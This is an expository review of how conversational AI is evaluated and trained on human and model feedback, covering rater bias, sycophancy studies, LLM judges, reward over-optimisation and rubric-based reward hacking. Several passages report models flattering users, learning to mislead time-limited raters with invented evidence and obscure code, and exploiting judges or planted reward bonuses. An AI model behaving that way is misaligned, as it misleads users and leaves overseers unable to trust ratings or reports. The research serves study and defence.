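Raters who share a bias can agree and all be wrong. Bai and colleagues told crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The workers could have discovered this by clicking on the links, but the team had not expected them to check many facts.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording affects how people judge replies. Some crowd workers gave replies an overall score, and others marked particular faults, such as factual errors and contradictions. The overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors. The researchers then instructed models to write more or less assertively, and compared the workers' marks with those of experts who checked more carefully. The workers missed more of the factual errors when the wording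 was assertive. The study also found signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

A reward model can learn the same bias. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. In the three cases where it was confidently wrong, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding reply with misleading information above one that admitted ignorance.

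Raters also reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined about 15,000 of Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. They used a language model to label each reply for features such as truthfulness, friendliness and whether it matched the user's views, then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose the reply. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, although it raised that chance by only several percentage points.

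They also wrote three replies to people who believed common misconceptions. The sycophantic reply agreed with the user, the second briefly corrected the mistake, and the third corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than the brief correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher almost half the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Raters can therefore prefer a good correction to a sycophantic reply, but only if the model being trained produces one and the rater can follow it.

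*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested raters on tasks with known answers. The raters had limited time to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about a long passage or written a working program. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

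The models had learned to present invented or selective evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests a hurried person would try. More time and better tools would probably have helped the raters find the correct answer, but there is no correct answer to find when judging a reply to Ruth.

### When the user is the judge

Users who rate replies to their own messages know what they wanted, but they also have a stake in what they hear.

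In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 language models with people who gave advice on personal matters. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50 percent more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between the two models by these ratings would have picked the sycophantic one, much as OpenAI did for a few days with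 its GPT-4o update.

The experiments measured what participants intended immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologised. Some participants may also have been in the right. But because they were assigned at random, the two groups had equally good reasons to apologise on average, so existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

Sympathy can also conflict with good advice, even when nobody sets out to make a model sycophantic. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from 298 written dialogues about ethically difficult situations. These users grew more emotional and justified their own conduct more with each turn. Popular chatbots generally stayed polite and safe, but some replies supported the user at the expense of responsibility, and others moralised rigidly. These failures became more likely as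 the users grew more emotional. Language models played the users and did most of the judging, with a small human check, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of failure that occur than of how common they are among real users.

### Model judges compared with people

Studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about whether language models can replace human judges. Zhang and Traum (2026) report close agreement between people and models in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*. They tested a chatbot that plays a character described in a short profile, and a version that also retrieves stories to enrich the profile. Two people and two models, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated replies from 1 to 5 at one point in each of 20 dialogues.

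| Reply | People's average | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without stories | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Chatbot with stories | 2.45 | 2.40 |
| What a person had written | 3.85 | 4.08 |

The averages are close and put the three sources in the same order, but averages can match even when judges disagree about every reply. For example, if a person rates two replies 2 and 4 and a model rates them 4 and 2, both averages are 3. Correlations between one person and one model ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 for ratings and from 0.29 to 0.65 for rankings. Correlations between the two people were 0.44 for ratings and 0.52 for rankings.

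The models therefore agreed with each person only moderately, about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Zhang and Traum found no significant difference between these correlations, but 20 dialogues are enough to detect only a large difference. One of the two human raters was also an author of the study.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StoryMI*, found much less agreement in therapeutic dialogue. They used language models as both therapist and client to generate conversations in the style of motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 of the conversations on six qualities, and the researchers correlated these ratings with those of two model judges.

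| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the counselling method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The result for empathy is weak evidence, though it looks the most damaging. Almost every score is a 5, so there is little variation to correlate. The experts gave the conversations from two of the six generating models average empathy scores of 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5, and the judges gave GPT-5-Nano's conversations 4.90 and 4.98.

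The two experts agreed well on adherence, with a weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.79. Adherence was therefore something a trained person could recognise, but neither judge's scores followed it closely.

A judge that applies a rubric as people would may still be measuring the wrong thing. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models as assistants that use online services to answer requests. Each of the 2,620 conversations began with a vague request, such as asking when the next big game is, and continued with two follow-up questions. A model judge scored each conversation on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. In a separate test, the judge decided whether each request had been fully resolved.

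The models' rankings by rubric and by success correlated at only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first on the rubric but resolved 56.3 percent of requests, the second-lowest share. It made the fewest calls to outside services, which raised its efficiency score, but it often left the user without an answer. GLM-5.2 came seventh on the rubric but resolved 67.9 percent of requests, the second-highest share.

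The correlation covers only nine models, so a single one can change it considerably. Without GPT-5.4-mini, it would be 0.64. The correctness score alone correlates with success at 0.60 across all nine models, so much of the problem comes from how the rubric combines its parts. The same model judge also measured success, although its success judgements agreed fairly well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the rubric). ToolTurns therefore shows that a plausible rubric can favour the wrong system, but not that rubrics usually do. It could detect the problem only because the requests had outcomes to check.

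### Participants' own reports as the reference

Most of these studies compare a model judge with people who read the conversation afterwards. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, September 2026) instead used participants' own reports. The conversations came from CANDOR, a collection of recordings of strangers who were asked to talk for at least 25 minutes. Afterwards, each participant answered questions about how enjoyable and successful the conversation had been. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1 for each of 1,636 conversations.

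Four models then judged the conversations from a transcript, and three of them also judged from the sound recording. The best correlation with the participants' scores was 0.32. When one of the 91 most successful conversations was paired with one of the 35 least successful, the models picked the more successful one in up to 94 percent of pairs, but always picking the longer one was right in 83 percent. For more ordinary pairs, no judge reached 70 percent, and always picking the longer one was right in 61 percent.

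This may partly explain why the other studies disagree. Zhang and Traum's judges had to tell a person's replies from those of a rather incoherent chatbot, which is a large difference. Judges seem to do much worse when all the conversations are reasonably good, and those are the cases that matter for improving a system that already works well.

Asking a judge to compare two conversations directly did not help much. Two of the models picked whichever conversation came first about 90 percent of the time. Züfle and colleagues also found that judges used different parts of the scale, so they stretched and shifted each judge's scores to match people's scores on 32 reference conversations. This makes scores from different judges comparable, but it can't make a judge more accurate, because it doesn't change how the judge ranks the conversations.

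The team also tested the judges on 200 telephone conversations in which people booked or changed a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. It compared the judges' choices with those of outside raters, who agreed with each other 84 percent of the time on which agent had handled the task better. The best model judge matched the raters' choice about 65 percent of the time, no better than always picking the shorter conversation. When strangers talked, greater length was instead a sign of success, so a judge has to know what a conversation is for before it can use length as a clue.

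The judges were Qwen and Phi-4 models, far from the strongest available in 2026, so stronger models might do better. Participants' reports are a more relevant reference than outsiders' opinions, because only the participants know whether they enjoyed themselves. But they gave these reports soon after talking, and Cheng and colleagues' participants would presumably also have reported that their conversations with the sycophantic model went well.

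### The argument that preferences are the wrong target

The evidence so far concerns how accurately people and models identify the reply someone would prefer. Some philosophers and AI researchers object that even a perfect judge of preferences would be judging the wrong thing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this objection.

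They argue that people's preferences come from their values and reasons, most of which a ranking of options leaves out. If Ruth prefers the sympathetic reply because it is kind, "kind" both describes the reply and gives a reason to choose it. Two people can also make the same choice for opposite reasons, and a model that learns only from their choices may act wrongly in a new situation where those reasons lead to different replies.

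Some values also cannot be traded on one scale, as when Ruth cannot choose between an hour of comfort and a week of leave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people are not irrational when their choices do not fit such a scale. Rational choice theory also does not address which preferences deserve to be satisfied, so someone who consistently prefers advice on how to humiliate a colleague still meets its conditions.

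In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert adds practical reasons for doubt. Preferences change during and after labelling, and they depend on how the question is framed. He also cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who pointed out that people have preferences about their preferences. Ruth might enjoy the flattering reply and wish she didn't, but a comparison would record only that she enjoyed it.

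Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. We already judge people in many roles this way. A doctor who prescribes whatever patients ask for may get excellent ratings and still be a bad doctor. The norms for a general-purpose assistant might require it to respect the user's decisions, be honest, and avoid making the user dependent on it. Under these norms, the flattering reply to Ruth would fail even if she gave it the highest rating.

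This addresses the problem that Cheng and colleagues found. More accurate preference data could not address it as well, because their participants really did prefer the sycophantic model. It also does not require everyone to want the same thing. Ruth and Daniel want different replies, but they could agree that an assistant should ask before giving advice.

Norms also need judges. Someone has to decide whether a message encouraged dependence or just comforted a lonely person, and that judge may be as biased as any rater. A norm can make the judgement easier by narrowing the question. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose when raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, and the experts in *StoryMI* agreed better on adherence to motivational interviewing than on the six qualities overall (0.79 compared with 0.51). But motivational interviewing has manuals and decades of practice, which general-purpose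 assistants lack.

Somebody also has to choose the norms, and people who disagree about replies may disagree about norms for the same reasons. Defenders of preferences can also argue that a norm against flattery would override the preference of Ines, who knows her own situation and may need encouragement to get through her presentation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that disputes about norms at least happen in public, where each side has to give reasons. Choosing norms therefore gives people a better way to argue about what a good conversation is, but developers still have to recognise one.

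### Comparing ratings with later benefit

A more direct test of immediate ratings would compare them with what users think and do later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took a step in this direction with models that advise people on purchases, restaurants and online courses. A user who rates such advice at once has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the prediction. The researchers therefore showed raters a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the buyer needed, before asking for feedback. Models trained on this delayed feedback served users better than models trained on immediate ratings. However, how Ruth will feel in a month is much harder to simulate than whether a television has a certain feature.

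Researchers have begun to study conversation over longer periods. Deng and colleagues cite a four-week randomised trial that linked heavy chatbot use with greater loneliness and dependency. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonelier people may simply have used it more.

A stronger test would randomly assign people who want personal advice to one of two versions of a system. Beforehand, they would say what they hope will be different in a month, so that researchers could judge the results by what they wanted at the start, even if the conversation changed it. They would rate the conversation immediately. A month later, an interviewer who did not know which version they had used would ask what they had done since and whether they regretted following the advice. If the version with the higher ratings also had the better results, developers would have good reason to trust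 ratings for this kind of conversation. If it had the worse results, the ratings would be misleading, and more raters or better reward models would not help.

In the same study, counsellors could score the transcripts by the norms of their profession and a model could score them with a rubric. Researchers could then compare how well each set of scores predicted the later reports. About 780 people would be enough to detect a correlation as weak as 0.1 by the usual statistical standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues might object that the later reports are not enough, since someone can be content with a result that wronged somebody else. Researchers would therefore also have to interview the colleague or relative on the other side of the conflict.

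## What happens when a learned measure of quality is optimised

Training on a reward model's scores could go wrong even if such a trial found that the scores matched how users judged ordinary replies a month later. Training changes which replies the policy writes, and the trial would have covered only the old ones. Over-optimisation means training so far on a learned score that real quality falls while the score still rises. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect score allows this in principle, and experiments have since measured how soon it happens and how much quality falls.

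### How a good score can pick bad replies

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 replies a model gives Ruth are ordinary. Their true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores each one exactly right. The remaining reply says "I'm so sorry" in every sentence. Its true quality is −1, but the reward model gives it 2, because more sympathy was always better in the replies it learned from. This reward model picks the better of two random replies 99.8 percent of the time.

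The developer now uses best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

| Replies sampled (n) | Chance of keeping the odd reply | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.26 |

Selecting replies by a learned measure of quality improves them a great deal at first, but too much selection makes them worse. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, because it makes high-scoring replies more likely, and the highest-scoring reply can be a strange one.

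Random errors alone would not cause the fall in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the case where the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. To find how far a reply's expected quality is above average, multiply how far its score is above average by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 2 points above average is 1 point better on average. Expected quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, but it keeps rising. For quality to fall, the errors must grow among the highest-scoring replies. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because training moves the policy towards text unlike any the reward model was trained on.

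### Summaries that people liked less and less

Stiennon and colleagues tested this with human raters. They trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, the labellers liked them less although the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually the model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

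One heavily trained policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model. Its summary of a Reddit user's complaint about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It used nearly the same phrases for posts about a gymnastics hobby and a shared password, and ended many summaries with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

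Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 summaries per post, to maximise either a learned reward or ROUGE, a hand-written measure of overlap with a reference text. Summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they optimised ROUGE. A learned reward can therefore be the better objective even though it eventually fails.

### The shape of the curve

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and treated the gold model's score as the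 true quality of the policy's replies.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, this depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

Choosing the best of 16 replies gives a KL of 1.84 and a d of 1.35. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives a d of 2.4. The gold scores followed two simple curves:

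best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a is how much quality improves with each unit of distance at first, and b is how quickly that improvement wears off. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling would peak at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing from about 150 replies. It would fall to 0.75 at a d of 3 and return to 0 at a d of 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted new results well for n as high as 60,000.

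With larger reward models, b was smaller, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times brought none. Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

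Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which skips the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

A synthetic gold model makes these measurements practical, but it limits what they can show. The gold model's labels are consistent, whereas two people comparing replies often disagree. It is also built in the same way as the models it is used to train, so it may share some of their errors, and a person might notice a decline that the gold score doesn't reflect. Most importantly for conversation, the experiment treats the gold score as the definition of quality. If InstructGPT's labellers preferred flattery, the gold score would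 rise as the policy learned to flatter. Gao and colleagues call this gap between the labels and what people really want the main limitation of their work.

### How much of the reward is length

The most familiar exploit is to write more. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small improvements to summaries, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the improved versions higher. The model did so about as often as people preferred the improved version when the edit made the summary longer. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the improved version about 76 percent of the time, but the model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time.

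Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much such a bias matters in training. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences and compared replies of similar length before and after reinforcement learning. If the policy had learned to write better replies, the reward should have risen within each length group. They also trained policies on a reward that depended on nothing except length:

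reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, a reply of 78 tokens earns 0.5 and a reply of 156 earns 1, whatever it says.

| Preferences | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions, human labels) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
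| RLCD (conversations, labels generated by a model) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates compare each policy with the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by language models. These judges may favour long replies, but that does not fully explain the result. On the WebGPT questions, the length-only policy's replies averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of comparisons. The longest of eight replies from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 percent. Training on length apparently also taught the policy to write more descriptively. Even so, training on the learned reward gained almost nothing over training on length alone.

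Human preferences in the WebGPT data were only slightly biased towards longer replies, which won 55.7 percent of the time. But length was the one pattern the reward model could learn easily, and it could not predict most of the other choices, so its scores depended heavily on length, with a correlation of 0.72. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores by making nearly every reply longer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

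OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case in a deployed product. OpenAI rolled it out in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger, and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

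OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the changes in training. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

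Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the cause. Despite the testers' impressions, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

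The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had added to training. If flattery raises those ratings, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI had no independent measure of quality, like lap time in racing, to check the ratings against. The testers' judgements were the closest thing to one, since they were based on OpenAI's written principles as well as the testers' own taste.

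OpenAI said it would now let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, add tests for sycophancy, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing and to put more emphasis on long-term satisfaction. These changes mostly supplement the reward with human judgement, and OpenAI did not claim to have found a reward that no model could exploit.

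The accounts are OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake. The company published no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes, and wrote only that each may have played a part. The case shows that a large company's usual checks can miss a harmful change in how a model converses, but there is no curve for it like those of Gao and colleagues.

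### Whether rubrics escape the problem

Experiments from 2026 show two ways a policy can exploit a rubric-based reward, although a rubric states what the reward is for and so might leave less room to exploit it. The judge may give credit for a criterion the reply does not meet, or the reply may meet every criterion and still be poor.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with its answers marked by either GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three models more capable than either judge, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers by the same rubrics.

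Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the policy's newly earned credits for meeting criteria all three reference models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. In a typical error, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when the answer included only one. In other errors, the judge credited a claim that the answer had only implied, or an answer that addressed the right topic without making the required statement.

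Training with a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. On medical questions, the three reference models chose the policy trained under the stronger judge over the original on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

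The rubrics help to explain this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. A longer answer could therefore earn more marks, much as the stock reply to Ruth earned full marks by including one item for each criterion. This evidence is a correlation. The reference judges were also models, although their marks on individual criteria agreed with experts' marks about as well as experts agree with each other.

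In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found for reward models. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, marked answers on a separate test. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72 percent. In science, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a merely stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but its scores would not fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. They acknowledge that this comparison cannot rule out the possibility that Claude's errors change as the policy changes.

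In these experiments, nobody knew beforehand which weakness the policy would find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately planted one by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, a particular word or a certain format. They tested four features on two sets of tasks, and a 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between step 68 and step 478. It usually found a feature sooner if good replies already tended to have it. This suggests that sympathy, which often belongs in a good reply to Ruth, would be easier to exploit than a feature unrelated to the task.

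On HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a planted bonus, but fell to 36.1 when the bonus rewarded self-praise. On instruction-following tasks, the strict test score was 33.3 after training without the bonus and 23.7 after training with it. Yet the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares replies, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the damage.

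### What the remedies achieve

Developers most often use the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that training settled at a smaller distance with the penalty, but that the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. In their experiments, the penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average reply to the WebGPT questions fell from 230 tokens to 120, but the length hardly changed in the other two cases, and the simulated annotators preferred the standard policy in all three. The penalty did prevent nonsense, as it had for the chatbot that Jaques and colleagues trained. With the length-only reward on conversations, the policy won 64 percent of comparisons when trained with the penalty and 51 percent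 when trained without it.

Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. The training score doesn't show this, since it usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compute how probable the same answers would be without the rubric. If the average log probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is 0.3. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted, and the developer stops training when it stops shrinking. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference models' rubric score peaked. But that score still measures only how well answers satisfy the rubric. On medical questions under the stronger judge, it was highest near the end of training, by which time judges without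 a rubric preferred the original policy.

*Rubric Dropout* instead makes the target harder to exploit. At each step, the program ignores a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria, so the policy can't rely on any one of them. It scores all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison is fair. Late in training, the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model in science was 57.4 with dropout and 50.4 without it. But the run without dropout had earlier peaked at 67.5, so stopping it there would have produced a better result than continuing with dropout.

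Developers can also collect fresh comparisons, so that people judge the strange replies the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and the total is:

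gold score = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

Four rounds would therefore add b × d × log 4, or about 1.4 × b × d, to the result of a single round. They derived this but did not test it, and it must fail for very large k because the gain cannot grow forever. Bai and colleagues provide some practical support, since their crowd workers preferred the policy trained on comparisons from every stage of the project. New comparisons can teach a reward model that Ruth does not want twelve apologies, but they cannot correct a preference the raters themselves hold, such as a liking for agreement.

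Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that developers cannot always afford a larger reward model, and reports that an ensemble helps. An ensemble should help most when its models make different mistakes. If one of three models overrates the apologetic reply, taking the lowest score catches the error. If all three learned from the same comparisons that longer is better, they will all overrate replies that are too long. Different judges may share weaknesses too. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of error in almost the same proportions.

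Changing the data or the criteria can remove a specific bias. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data for the technical questions so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy wrote shorter replies than the model it started from, and the simulated annotators still preferred it to the standard policy 57 percent of the time. But the same step reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. For rubrics, *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria that penalise faults, and Tian and colleagues had already found that such criteria worked better for video scripts.

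Verifiable rewards can protect the parts of a reply that a program can check, which is one reason to mix them with learned scores, as DeepSeek did for R1. A fact checker might have prevented some of the loss of accuracy in the medical experiment, but not the larger loss of conciseness. The balance between the signals also matters. OpenAI was already rewarding correctness when it added the thumbs-up ratings, and it reported that the new combination still made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

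### Whether better judges would solve it

There is good evidence that better judges reduce the damage. In the synthetic experiments, the gold score fell more slowly with larger reward models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Gandhi and colleagues reported that the tricks their policy had learned worked less well on a much stronger model. But larger reward models are not always better judges. Of the two that Stiennon and colleagues tested, the larger wrongly scored a post's title copied out twice above the single title about 42 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the smaller one.

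Policies are also improving, and a more capable policy might find errors in the learned measure that a weaker one would miss. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Gao and colleagues saw no more over-optimisation in their larger policy, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw about the same amount of exploitation in policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. However, these policies are all far weaker than the strongest current models, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once a policy can deliberately manipulate its judge.

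To settle the question for conversation, researchers would have to vary both the size of the policy and the strength of the judge, and measure the results with people. They could train three sizes of policy against each of four judges, continue well past the point where developers normally stop, and save ten versions from each run. Measuring a version's win rate to within 3 percentage points would take about 1,000 human comparisons, so all 120 versions would need about 120,000. Bai and colleagues collected nearly that many on helpfulness alone.

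Developers could expect the problem to shrink if the decline after the peak became smaller with each better judge, even when the policy improved too. If the decline stayed the same size when both improved, better judges would only offset the effect of better policies. The researchers would also have to ask some users again a month later, because a policy that had learned to flatter could keep winning comparisons.
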